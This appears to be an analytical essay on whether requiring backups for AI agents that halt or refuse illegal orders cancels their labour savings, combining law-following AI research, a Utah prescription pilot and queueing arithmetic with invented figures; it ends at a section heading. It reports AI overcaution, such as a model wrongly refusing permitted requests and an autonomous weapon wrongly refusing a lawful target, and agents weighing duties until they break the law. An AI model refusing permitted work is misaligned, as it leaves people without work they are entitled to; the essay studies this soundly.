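# Whether mandatory redundancy erases the economic case for AI agents

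## What it means to require a backup for an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Given a goal, it can search records, fill in forms, send messages and place orders without waiting for a person between steps. Organisations adopt agents largely to save on human labour. But an agent can stop partway, leaving the people who rely on its work to wait or go without. One answer is mandatory redundancy, a legal duty to keep a working substitute ready in case an AI agent stops or refuses. Its obvious drawback is that someone has to pay for the substitute even in months when the agent never stops.

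Definitions of "agent" vary. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, reserves the term for systems that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. The article concedes that this is almost certainly too demanding for a statute, because a system that does most of those tasks raises most of the same problems. A looser definition works better for backups, because even a program that does only one job well can leave people stranded when it stops.

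Below, "halt" means any case in which the agent stops before the task is done. The agent may refuse, it may break down, or the company that supplies the underlying model may withdraw it.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Refusal is the only kind of halt that designers would build in on purpose. In the proposal for law-following AI, a loyal agent does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. If its designers aimed only at loyalty, the agent will also break the law whenever that serves the principal and the risk of detection is low enough. O'Keefe and colleagues call such a system an "AI henchman". A law-following agent is also loyal, but only within the law.

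O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, briefly define a law-following agent as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. For example, it refuses to forge an invoice, and it agrees to collect a genuine debt but will not threaten the debtor.

Human agents already work under a rule like this. The preprint of the article, *Law-Following AI* (2025), explains that under agency law, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and following the principal's orders does not excuse the agent from personal liability. Fear of prison or a lawsuit helps keep human agents to that rule. Software has no such fear, so the proposal builds the restraint into the design.

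The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues is more modest than its name suggests. It does not require perfect obedience to every statute, and it would let an agent take some legal risk where the law is unclear. They are most confident that the requirement is justified for agents that exercise government power, and unsure when it is justified elsewhere. That uncertainty matters for the question of cost because it extends to private businesses, such as clinics and hauliers, for which a backup would be a significant expense.

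Some refusals will be mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, which complied with between 71 and 85 percent of requests that broke none of the company's content rules. The model dates from early 2025 and is now old, and content rules are not statutes, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would wrongly refuse a lawful order. But they show that a system can be too cautious as well as too compliant. The workshop proceedings contain a grimmer case, in which an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allies relying on it.

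### When stopping breaks a duty

Refusal is often the safe choice for an AI agent, because an agent that does nothing usually breaks no law. An agent that declines to send a fraudulent email, for example, leaves everyone where they were. But refusal can cause problems when the agent has already begun a task that other people cannot easily take over.

Take a lorry driver with a load of live cattle. Halfway through the trip he reaches the legal limit on driving hours, and the haulier orders him to carry on. The order is unlawful. But if he parks in the heat and walks away, the animals may die, and a carrier who has taken charge of animals will commonly owe them care until someone else takes over. (A home carer who leaves a helpless patient in the middle of a shift is in much the same position. The exact duties differ by country and by trade.)

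Now suppose the haulier knowingly scheduled a trip that could not fit within the legal hours and sent no relief driver. The driver can still refuse, but refusing now means losing a load of cattle, and the haulier can argue that driving on is the lesser wrong. The same trick works on a software agent in charge of the trip. A principal who wants a law-following agent to break the law can arrange the job so that stopping at any point hurts somebody, without tampering with the agent's design. An agent that weighs one legal duty against another may then decide to break the law.

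In one of the preprint's examples, withholding something is itself the illegal act. A prisoner needs a dose of medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight, and a warden has the doses withheld to punish him for disrespect. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids prison officials to withhold treatment with deliberate indifference to a serious medical need, so the prisoner can sue a human warden. The preprint argues that he could not sue an "AI warden", an agent that runs the prison by sending orders to its staff. The prisoner would miss the same doses if the AI warden had no plan against anyone but halted over an unrelated illegal order, and nobody else could authorise the medicine. A court might well find no deliberate indifference in the halt itself, but it could take a harsher view of officials who knew that nobody would step in.

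Those officials are also the ones the law can act on today. O'Keefe (2025) observes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so for now they have no legal duties. When an agent abandons a task, any breach is therefore by the prison, haulier or clinic that deployed it. O'Keefe would change this by making agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. An agent could then have a duty not to obey and a duty not to stop at the same time. The published article ends with a research agenda of ten questions, including how rigorously an agent should follow the law, but none covers what it should do when those duties conflict.

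The current allocation of duties suits a backup rule fairly well, because the deployer owes the duty to finish the work and is also the one who can arrange a backup.

### Overriding the agent or replacing it

A cheaper remedy is to let a person overrule the refusal. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible refusal needs reasons, a way for people to override it in some cases, and a record of who takes on the liability. They would let a user override a refusal based on the act being illegal or unethical, provided the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it. In one of their examples, a passenger on the way to hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. They would not let a user override a refusal that protects bystanders, since the bystanders never agreed to the risk, or one that reports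 an inability to act, such as a flat battery.

An override of this sort would make law-following AI ineffective in the cases it is meant for. An agent that breaks the law whenever its principal accepts responsibility for the consequences does little to restrain that principal, especially a government that is immune from lawsuits. An override also can't restart an agent that has crashed or that its developer has withdrawn.

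The remaining option is to arrange the deployment so that someone or something else can finish the task. Slavkovik and colleagues come close to this with a cleaning robot that declines to mop up a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor later. The refusal does little harm because the second robot exists. Their nurse robot, which has no such backup, ignores a patient's request for water in order to help another patient who is going into cardiac arrest and whose own robot is not close by. This is the right choice, but it leaves the first patient without water.

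The substitute must finish the lawful part of the work and nothing else. If a driver hauling cattle refuses to exceed his legal hours, a relief driver can complete the delivery within his own. But a relief driver who agrees to exceed his limit only gives the haulier a way around the first driver's refusal.

### Standby staff, parallel systems and handover

In a hypothetical case, a company that owns clinics runs an AI agent that renews prescriptions at all hours for people with long-term conditions. The agent reads a patient's record, asks about symptoms and side effects, checks the drug against the patient's other medicines, and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The company then makes an illegal deal with a drug maker and rewrites the agent's instructions so that every renewal steers the patient to that maker's product. The agent cannot renew anything without taking part in the scheme, so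 it stops. Many patients still have weeks of tablets left, but a man with epilepsy who put off asking for his renewal will take his last one that night.

The first backup the company could have had is standby staff, people paid to be available to take over tasks. Here they would be clinicians with the authority to renew prescriptions and enough recent practice to do it safely. They would also have to be free when the halt comes, so a skilled doctor with a full waiting room would not be enough.

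A parallel system is a second automated system that can do the task, or its essential part, when the first one stops. It could be another agent built on a different company's model, or a much simpler program that grants a few days' extension of an unchanged prescription, where the law allows that, and leaves the rest for later. If both systems depend on the same model, withdrawing that model stops them both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

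Both depend on handover, the transfer of an unfinished task, with its records and permissions, to a person or another system. A clinician who cannot see which renewals the agent has already sent may send some twice and miss others. Even with that list, a clinician who has no login for the pharmacy network cannot send the rest. Handover requires mostly preparation, which the deployer has to pay for before anything goes wrong.

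### Backup and review

The cost of a backup is separate from the cost of human review, though the two are easily confused because deployers of agents often pay for review as well. Reviewers check the agent's output for errors, so they have nothing to review during a halt, when standby staff produce the output instead.

A programme in Utah illustrates the difference between checking an AI agent's work and keeping a backup for it. Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes as routine, guideline-based work in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians check the output in real time for the first 250 patients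 and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, instead reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the system handles renewals in that class autonomously. On either count, real-time checking is a start-up cost that falls away as evidence accumulates, whereas a backup is a standing cost, and the need for one, if anything, grows as the doctors move on to other work.

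The Utah system also refers complex or uncertain cases to clinicians. This is handover of individual cases while the agent keeps working, and it should not count as a backup for a total stop, in which all copies of an agent halt at once. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, while physicians still checked the work, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91 percent of the time. The sample was small, and the company's own physicians supplied the data. If, for illustration, the other 28 percent all went to clinicians, a total stop would send clinicians about three and a half times as many cases as usual, without the agent's preparatory work on any of them.

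Becker's also reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance. Insurance can compensate a patient after an injury, but it does not renew a prescription.

### The objection from cost

Neither the law-following article nor the workshop proceedings propose a duty to keep a backup. The idea is an inference from both. If the law requires agents to refuse, and some refusals leave people stranded, the law may also have to require deployers to keep a backup. One could instead rely on liability, and expect a haulier who has to pay for dead cattle to hire relief drivers without being told to. Workshop participants disagreed about how well liability would discipline private deployers. Sceptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance seems not to have improved security practices much. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

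O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar problem with legal advice. An agent that had to consult a human lawyer at every legal question would lose much of its efficiency, and they concede that their proposal would be much less attractive if law-following were "a large and unavoidable tax on the efficiency of AI agents". They reply that AI systems are becoming good enough at legal reasoning to do most of the lawyer's work themselves, at the speed of software. That seems a fair answer about lawyers, but it does not apply to backups. Better legal reasoning should reduce mistaken refusals, but it would not prevent justified refusals, breakdowns or the withdrawal of models.

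The preprint describes every law-following constraint as a tax on the principal's goals and predicts healthy demand for henchmen if the market offers them. A backup rule that applied only to law-following agents would add to that demand. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover every kind of halt, whether or not the agent is built to refuse.

The objection is that automation saves nothing if every agent needs a full substitute. The clinic company in the invented example used to pay clinicians to renew prescriptions. If it must now pay the same clinicians to wait in case the agent stops, it has the same wage bill as before and must also pay for the agent. No sensible company would deploy the agent on those terms, and patients would lose any benefits it offered, such as renewals at midnight.

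The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the argument's weak point is the word "full". It assumes that the substitute must do all of the agent's work from the first hour, and that an hour of waiting costs as much as an hour of renewing prescriptions. Neither has to be true. The man with epilepsy needs his renewal tonight, while a patient with three weeks of tablets can wait for the agent to come back. A backup for only the patients who can't wait is much smaller than a backup for everyone.

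## When backup costs exceed the savings

Even a backup for only the most urgent patients may cost more than the agent saves. A short formula shows where the line falls. With every amount counted per month,

net saving = N(h − a) − S·s − F

N is the number of tasks, each of which costs h when a person does it and a when the agent does it. The gross saving, before the deployer pays for any backup, is N(h − a). S is the number of seats and s is the price of each, where a seat is one standby post filled around the clock, or about 730 hours a month. F is the cost of the systems that hand over unfinished tasks and of the practice that keeps standby staff able to do the work.

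### The invented example in figures

Suppose the clinic company from the invented example renews 100,000 prescriptions a month. A clinician spends 12 minutes on each renewal and costs $50 an hour, so h is $10. The agent's cost per renewal, a, is $1. At $50 an hour, a seat costs $36,500 a month, and the company spends another $100,000 on handover systems and staff practice.

The gross saving is then $900,000 a month. If the company keeps five seats, it pays $182,500 for them and is still $617,500 ahead after F. It breaks even at about 21.9 seats. (Five is only a stand-in. The right number depends on how many patients can't wait, and for how long.)

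Doing every renewal by hand would take 20,000 hours a month, or 27.4 seats. So the company can afford a backup with up to 80 percent of the capacity needed to fully replace the agent.

| Seats (invented example) | Share of full capacity | Monthly cost of seats | Net saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | $182,500 | $617,500 |
| 10 | 37% | $365,000 | $435,000 |
| 21.9 | 80% | $800,000 | $0 |
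| 27.4 | 100% | $1,000,000 | −$200,000 |

The bottom row shows the cost objection in its pure form, and it does not depend on the invented figures. A backup that can do all of the work at the old wage costs N·h, which is the old wage bill. Subtracting that and F from the gross saving leaves −N·a − F. This is negative for any agent that costs anything to run, and even a free agent would leave the company worse off by F.

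By the same algebra, the largest backup a deployer can afford, as a share of full capacity, is 1 − a/h − F/(N·h). For the clinic company, this is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 80 percent. The share shrinks when the agent is not much cheaper than a person or when F is large relative to the size of the operation, and both conditions occur in practice.

### How large the gross saving is

The invented agent does a ten-dollar job for one dollar, which may be too generous. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, and tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, at only 20 to 25 percent. When a bank takes on new customers, McKinsey expects the bank's experts to review 10 to 20 percent of the agents' runs. In its illustration, opening an account takes five to seven agents and two to four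 teams of people to oversee them. Even with this oversight, the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

The saving is 80 percent whether we compare the low ends of the ranges or the high ends. If the clinic company saved 80 percent instead of 90, it would still clear $517,500 a month with five seats and would break even at about 19. The invented figure of 90 percent is optimistic, but not wildly so. However, McKinsey sells advice on deploying agents, and its figures are estimates for an illustrative workflow rather than a bank's audited accounts. They also exclude the cost of keeping people on standby in case the agents stop.

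Measured savings can be far smaller. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) analysed the use of a model with a human fallback in *GDPval*, a set of tests that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. An expert tries the model, reviews its output and tries again if the result is not good enough. If the model never succeeds, the expert does the task. They concluded that this could still save time and money compared with an expert working alone.

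When OpenAI announced GDPval, it claimed that frontier models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that GDPval's own figure for GPT-5 is a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times after experts have reviewed the output and redone the failures. Review time alone would cap the speed-up at 3.6 times even if the model never failed.

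For the clinic company, a speed-up of 1.39 would save $2.81 on each ten-dollar renewal, before the agent's own running cost. After paying for five seats and F, the company would lose about $1,900 a month on the project. At a speed-up of 1.12, the gross saving would barely cover F. At the cap of 3.6, the company would break even at about 17 seats.

The lower figures are probably too low for a routine job today. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models have surpassed it. GDPval's tasks took professionals seven hours on average, compared with 12 minutes for a renewal, and its experts reviewed every output. In one respect, though, its human fallback costs less than standby, because the expert who redoes a failed task is already working on it. Even so, a company that assumes a saving of 90 percent and gets 28 percent will blame the backup for a shortfall that comes mostly from the agent.

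### Savings on paper and savings in cash

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, IBM engineer Goujon (2026) gives a fuller cost model for a group of agents that look after a large organisation's computer systems. His reference case has 500 components that produce 36,500 alerts and incidents a year, which cost €4.98 million to handle by hand. The agents save €1.69 million of that. Goujon subtracts 20 percent of that saving for supervising their work and about €101,000 for their mistakes, which leaves €1.25 million.

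He sets a yearly cost of €450,000 against this. People who govern the agents account for 60 percent of that cost, and the use of AI models for only 7 percent. In his central scenario, net savings are therefore 2.78 times the cost. The ratio rises to 4.74 in his optimistic scenario and falls to 0.86 in his conservative one, where the agents cost more than they save. Supervision and errors affect the ratio most. Changing only these two to their conservative values cuts the central ratio from 2.78 to 1.54.

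Goujon also separates efficiency gains from cash savings. If an agent frees up a tenth of everyone's week and nobody leaves, the organisation gets more done but pays the same wages. He uses p for the share of net savings that turns into lower spending within the year. In the central scenario, the agents pay for themselves in cash once p reaches about 36 percent. The threshold is 21 percent in the optimistic scenario, while in the conservative one the agents don't pay for themselves even at 100 percent.

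Goujon makes clear that all these values are assumptions, and his work has not been peer reviewed. He leaves out the cost of building the system, and the people in his model govern and supervise agents rather than stand by to replace them. But the distinction between efficiency and cash also applies to backups. The clinic company's agent saves $1 million worth of clinicians' time a month. With five seats and F, the company spends $382,500 a month in cash, so to come out ahead it must cut its wage bill by more than 38 percent of the value of that time. Without a backup, 10 percent would do. A company that does not want to dismiss its clinicians will find a backup harder to fund than the formula suggests.

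### Small deployers

Another invented example is a small clinic that renews 5,000 prescriptions a month with the same agent. It needs one seat and spends $10,000 a month on handover and practice. The gross saving is $45,000 and the backup costs $46,500, so the clinic loses $1,500 a month. It would need about 5,170 renewals a month to break even.

The agent saves both companies $9 per renewal, but the five seats cost the large company less than $2 per renewal, while one seat costs the small clinic more than $7. The clinic can't buy a fifth of a seat if someone has to be available overnight. Processing its renewals by hand would take only 1,000 hours a month, so a single seat already provides 73 percent of the capacity needed to do them all that way. If two such clinics could share the seat, each would be $16,750 a month ahead.

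Other kinds of fixed cost have the same effect. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) describes a hypothetical team that reviews software projects before a company approves them. After automation, each type of review needs 66 hours of human support a month, however many reviews there are. For a type that comes up five times a month, total human work rises from 120 hours to 174, or 1.45 times the original. With 95 reviews a month and the same effort on each, total human work falls to 0.93 times the original. The support in this example is upkeep, but a seat has the same effect because its cost does not fall when there are fewer tasks.

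Goujon also finds that an organisation needs a minimum number of components to reach his target of savings at 2.5 times cost: about 260 in the optimistic scenario, 450 in the central one and 1,950 in the conservative one. In a McKinsey example, an agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers raises the total to between $15,000 and $20,000 but lowers the cost per customer from $4–6 to $3–4.

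A bank of that size would struggle with a backup rule written for hospitals. At McKinsey's estimate of roughly $40 to $120 per customer, it would save $100,000 to $300,000 a year on 2,500 customers. One round-the-clock seat costs $438,000 a year at the price in the invented example, more than the bank would save. The bank hardly needs that seat, because most people can wait until morning to open an account. Requiring one anyway would end automation there without protecting anybody, and it would give an advantage to large banks that can spread the cost.

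### What the objection assumes

The claim that backups erase the economic case for agents rests on four premises:

1. The backup must be able to do all of the agent's work.
2. Standby staff do nothing useful while they wait.
3. The deployer would not have paid for any of this without the rule.
4. Only the deployer's own gains and losses count.

Each of these is true of some deployments. The objection needs them to be true in general.

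### Whether the backup must match full capacity

For some tasks, the cost of a backup necessarily cancels the labour savings. If an agent answers emergency calls, every call is urgent, and a backup with half the agent's capacity would leave half the callers waiting. The case for using an agent there would have to rest on speed or accuracy, since by the algebra above it can't save labour.

Prescription renewals are different because most patients have tablets left. But a backup for a fifth of the patients may need more than a fifth of the staff. Canale makes this point about the exceptions that agents pass to people in normal operation. If 20 percent of cases go to people and take twice the average time, those cases account for 40 percent of the original labour. If each one then takes people 50 percent longer, the share rises to 60 percent.

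Something similar could easily happen to the clinic company. Patients who ask for a renewal on their last day may have more complicated histories than average, and clinicians would be working without the agent's preparation. If the urgent fifth of renewals took up 60 percent of full capacity, the company would need 16.4 seats and its net saving would fall from $617,500 to $200,000 a month. Even on these unfavourable assumptions, the company would not need full backup capacity.

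### Whether standby staff are idle

The formula counts the full cost of each seat, as if the clinician in it did no other work that month. Clinicians on standby could see patients or answer messages, provided they can drop that work at short notice. If half of their hours went to work that the company would otherwise pay someone else to do, five seats would in effect cost $91,250 and the net saving would rise to $708,750.

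Reviewing the agent's output is an especially suitable job for backup staff, because if the agent stops completely, they are freed from review just when the company needs them. Suppose 70 cents of the agent's one-dollar cost goes to review, in line with McKinsey's banking estimate. The clinic company would then already be paying for 1,400 hours of review a month, or nearly two seats. It could count those towards its five only if the reviewers had the authority to renew prescriptions and worked when patients might need them, including at night.

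Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. Two systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability with human help, one needed review on 39.2 percent of cases and the other on 29.6 percent. They differed because one system's stated confidence was better at identifying the cases that needed a person.

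This is a measurement rather than a consultancy's estimate, though most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to businesses. The 76 percent target is also far too low for prescribing, but a gap of that size would matter to the clinic company. With 100,000 renewals a month and an illustrative five minutes per review, the worse system would need 800 more hours of review, which is more than one seat. The company would earn less from that agent but would have more people available when it stopped. As agents improve and need less review, fewer reviewers are available to take over, and the company has to pay for standby staff as a separate expense.

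Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, treat human labour in the opposite way from the objection. They consider an agent that works through a case step by step and passes some steps to a person. Their expected cost per case is

c_A·E[T] + (c_H − c_A)·E[K]

where E[T] is the expected number of steps, E[K] is the expected number of steps passed to a person, and c_A and c_H are the costs of a step done by the agent and by a person. (They write E[K] as a sum over the states that a case can be in.) A second equation adds a penalty, λ, for every step that the agent takes alone and gets wrong.

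Pal and Bhattacharya used records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company to see how the two costs trade off. A simulated agent learned from the earlier cases and handled the later ones, choosing whatever step people had most often taken next. It passed a step to a person when it had too few similar records, when people's past choices at that point varied too much, or when a lot of money was involved. As the researchers allowed more variation in past choices, human interventions fell from 3.02 per case to 1.90, and the share of cases completed safely fell from 55.6 to 45.2 percent.

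Loosening the rule would save the company 112 interventions per hundred cases, but it would also mishandle about ten more purchases. That would be worth it only if a mishandled purchase cost less than about eleven interventions. The test is crude because the simulated agent is far simpler than a modern language model and a step counted as correct only if it matched what people had done.

If the agent passes every step to a person, the first equation reduces to c_H·E[T], the cost of doing the case by hand. A total stop would require the same labour, but the equation includes its cost only while people are working. The objection assumes that backup staff do nothing useful between halts, a period these equations leave out. McKinsey, Goujon and Chatrath and colleagues likewise count people who review, supervise or take over work, but none of them includes the cost of waiting. Their figures are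 therefore good evidence that human labour can dominate the cost of running an agent, but they give little indication of what a standby rule would add.

### Whether the cost is new

A redundancy rule costs a deployer only the extra money the deployer would not have spent anyway. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that even a company interested only in profit should preserve human expertise, because it protects revenue and speeds up recovery when a system fails. If the clinic company would have kept three seats for its own reasons, a rule requiring five would add only two, and the added cost would be $73,000 a month rather than the $182,500 for all five.

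The argument is plausible, but no measurements support it, and it holds only for companies that would keep an adequate backup out of self-interest. A rule would change nothing for them, but it would impose a new cost on companies that would not otherwise keep one. Some companies evidently don't see that a backup is in their interest until they need it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* mentions companies that bet against human expertise and are now hiring the same experts to repair the damage.

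A stronger reason to doubt the premise is that many deployers keep paying the people whose work the agent does. Suppose the clinic company turns only 60 percent of the avoided hours into lower spending. The other 8,000 hours a month, equivalent to 11 seats, are still on its payroll. It could roster some of those clinicians for standby without hiring anyone. But if they now see other patients, the company has already counted that work in its savings and loses some of it whenever it puts them on standby.

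The number of staff who could take over if an agent stopped depends on how much of their work it has replaced. In Goujon's model, major incidents are 5 percent of events and 55 percent of the original cost, and agents take over only a fifth of that work. About two thirds of the human cost remains. Such an organisation still employs specialists who handle difficult failures every week and could cover for the agents. A clinic company whose agent handles every renewal has no such specialists. The objection that backup costs erase the savings is therefore strongest for the deployers that automate most, though they also have the largest savings to pay for a backup.

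### The firm's account and the public's

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose keeping people working alongside agents, but concede that human time and training are expensive and could cancel out the benefits of automation. They reply that an agent's worth is the value of a successful task multiplied by the success rate, minus the human costs and the costs of errors. They count costs to society among the costs of errors, so spending more on people can increase the total if it prevents enough harm.

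The position paper's argument is correct but incomplete, and it gives no figures. No single party bears all those costs. A haulier pays for its relief drivers, and usually for at least part of the loss when cattle die. A clinic company pays for standby clinicians, but if its agent stops and a patient has a seizure, the harm falls on the patient and a hospital provides the treatment. Counting only the company's own money would leave out most of that harm and expense.

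Lijo describes the same problem with unchecked mistakes. Two analysts use an AI model to draft the same report. One spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, and the other spends six minutes and sends the report off with the errors in it. The second analyst looks more efficient if only drafting time is counted, because somebody else will have to deal with the errors later. Lijo proposes stating how much work an error would have to cause before the tool was no longer worth using. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only when an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that act on a person's behalf, similarly counts human takeover, recovery from failures and the resources spent on unfinished tasks as costs, and records who bears each one.

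A backup should be assessed the same way. For the clinic company, five seats plus F cost $3.39 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a total stop happens once a year and, without a backup, costs the company $1 million in lost business and costs patients and hospitals $4 million. Suppose also that five seats would prevent all of this harm. The public's account below combines the company's result with the harm to third parties.

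| Yearly result (all figures invented) | Company's account | Public's account |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 |
| Agent without a backup | $9.80 million | $5.80 million |
| Agent with five seats | $7.41 million | $7.41 million |
| Agent with a full-capacity backup | −$2.40 million | −$2.40 million |

Without a requirement, the company would run the agent with no backup, but the public is better off with five backup seats. Requiring them would cost the company $2.39 million a year and save patients and hospitals $4 million, and the company would still be far better off than before it had the agent. The backup therefore doesn't erase the economic case for automation here, though the company has a financial incentive to say it does.

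A rule could also require too much backup. If the law demanded full capacity, the company would give up the agent, and everyone would be back in the first row of the table. The public would lose $5.8 million a year compared with having an agent and no backup. Concern for third parties justifies adding backup seats only until another seat costs more than the harm it prevents.

That point depends on figures that are much harder to find than wages. If a stop cost patients and hospitals only $2 million, the public too would be slightly better off without the five seats, by $390,000 a year. The same would be true if the original $5 million stop came every two years instead of every year. The table also assumes that clinicians who no longer renew prescriptions find equally valuable work. If they don't, part of the company's gain comes at their expense, and the agent is worth less to the public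 with or without a backup.

Full liability to patients and hospitals would bring the two accounts together, because the company would then face the whole $5 million itself.

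## How many people a backup needs

The five seats that the clinic company kept in the invented example were a placeholder. The right number depends on how many renewals the agent drops, and even more on whether it drops them one at a time or all together. One agent might halt on one renewal in a hundred, spread evenly over the year. Another might run all year except for one total stop lasting a little over three and a half days. Both have the same failure rate, but one or two clinicians on standby can cover the first agent, while covering the second takes about 33.

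### Halts that come one at a time

A few people can cover many agents if the halts are independent, meaning that one halt doesn't make another more likely. Few agents then need help at once, so the same clinician can take over one renewal at 9:00 and another at 9:30. Call centres rely on this effect, called pooling, and have a standard way to calculate how many people they need.

The calculation starts with the offered load, which is the average number of people who would be busy if no request ever had to wait:

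A = λ/μ

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number one person can handle per hour. The clinic company receives about 137 renewal requests an hour, and a clinician can handle five. If the agent passes 1 percent of the requests to people, λ is 1.37 and the load is 0.27, so a single clinician would be busy 27 percent of the time.

Requests bunch up by chance, so some will arrive while that clinician is busy. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer, gives the probability that a request has to wait when N people are on duty:

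P(wait) = X / (X + Σ Aⁱ/i!), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) · N/(N − A)

X covers the cases where everyone is busy, and the sum, which runs from i = 0 to N − 1, covers those where somebody is free. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also requires N to be larger than A. Otherwise work arrives at least as fast as people can do it, and the queue grows for as long as the halt lasts.

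With one seat, 27 percent of the patients whose renewals the agent passes on would wait, for an average of about 17 minutes. A second seat would cut that share to 3 percent and the average wait to about seven minutes. Two seats cost $73,000 a month, or 8 percent of the $900,000 gross saving. If all halts were like this, cost would be a weak objection to requiring a backup.

For larger loads, planners often use a shortcut called square-root staffing:

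N ≈ A + β√A

The margin above the load grows only with the square root of the load, because random highs and lows partly cancel out in a large group. A higher β means shorter waits. The table below sets β at 1 and rounds up to a whole seat, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of patients have to wait. The net saving is $900,000 minus the cost of the seats and the $100,000 a month for handover systems and staff practice.

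| Share of renewals halted (invented example) | Offered load | Seats | Chance of a wait | Net saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 1 | 27% | $763,500 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5 | 18% | $617,500 |
| 50% | 13.7 | 18 | 20% | $143,000 |
| 100% | 27.4 | 33 | 22% | −$404,500 |

The company's five seats are about right if the agent halts on a tenth of renewals, for example because it refuses to handle one class of drugs. If it halts on more than 18 percent, there is more work than five people can handle.

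### When every copy stops at once

Covering a total stop takes 33 seats, well above the 21.9 at which the company breaks even. Even 28 seats, which is arguably enough for this job, would be above break-even. At that level, 87 percent of patients would wait, but only for about 20 minutes, which does no harm to someone renewing a prescription. With only five seats, clinicians would handle 25 of the 137 requests that arrive each hour, and after eight hours about 900 patients would be waiting. If the company has to serve everyone, not only the urgent cases, covering a total stop costs more than the agent saves.

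In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) examines the same contrast for a country in which every car drives itself. A government might stop traffic there by jamming wireless signals or closing roads on digital maps, and Goodall considers whether remote drivers could get the cars moving again. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported that its test cars in California disengaged once every 397 hours in 2018. At that rate, if each case took a person five minutes, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States in ordinary conditions. In a lockdown, every car would need a driver at the same time. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road on average, nearly eight times the number of operators for the whole country, some of whom would be off duty.

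The rate from 2018 is old and a lockdown is not the same as a refusal, but the figures suggest how much more help users would need if every agent stopped. A car that needs five minutes of help in 397 hours needs a person for about one minute in 4,800. If every car needed a person at once, the load would be about 4,800 times as large as usual. For the clinic company, it would be 100 times as large. As agents improve, they pass fewer tasks to people in normal operation. A company that sizes its standby team by those tasks will keep fewer people, so a total stop will leave a larger share of its users without help.

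Some agents can also halt together while the rest keep running. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) calculated how many staff a remote support centre needs when its work arrives in large batches. In their example, a driverless car approaching a confusing stretch of road sends the centre a description of its situation. The centre simulates many ways the next moments could unfold and gives each one to a different operator, so one request occupies many people at once. Each operator chooses or draws a path for the car.

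The standard theory behind square-root staffing lets the rate of requests and the number of staff grow together. Daw and colleagues instead let the staff grow in proportion to the size of a batch, which in their model is one car's request split into many pieces. They conclude that a remote centre would still be substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a total stop, because the batch there is made up of requests from many cars, but the point about scaling staff with batch size does.

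Suppose the clinic company's agent passes on 1,000 renewals a month, as before, but in ten batches of 100. The average load is still 0.27, so a company that looked only at its monthly average would miss the effect of batching. Each batch contains 20 hours of work, which would take two clinicians ten hours. Finishing within one hour would take 20 clinicians, or 40 for a batch twice as large.

Pooling also saves less when each task takes a long time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated Dutch lorries that a remote operator drives for the whole trip. An operator could move to another lorry only when the first was loading, unloading or finished for the day. The fleet needed at most 0.6 operators per lorry to avoid delays, and 0.4 were enough if the hauliers accepted small delays.

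These lorries have no driving software, so the simulation gives a rough idea of the staff a self-driving fleet would need if its software stopped everywhere. A fleet of 1,000 lorries would need 400 to 600 remote drivers. That is cheaper than a driver for each lorry, but it is a very large team to keep on standby. The simulation leaves out everything a driver does besides driving, so a haulier carrying live cattle would need more people.

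### Why refusals may come together

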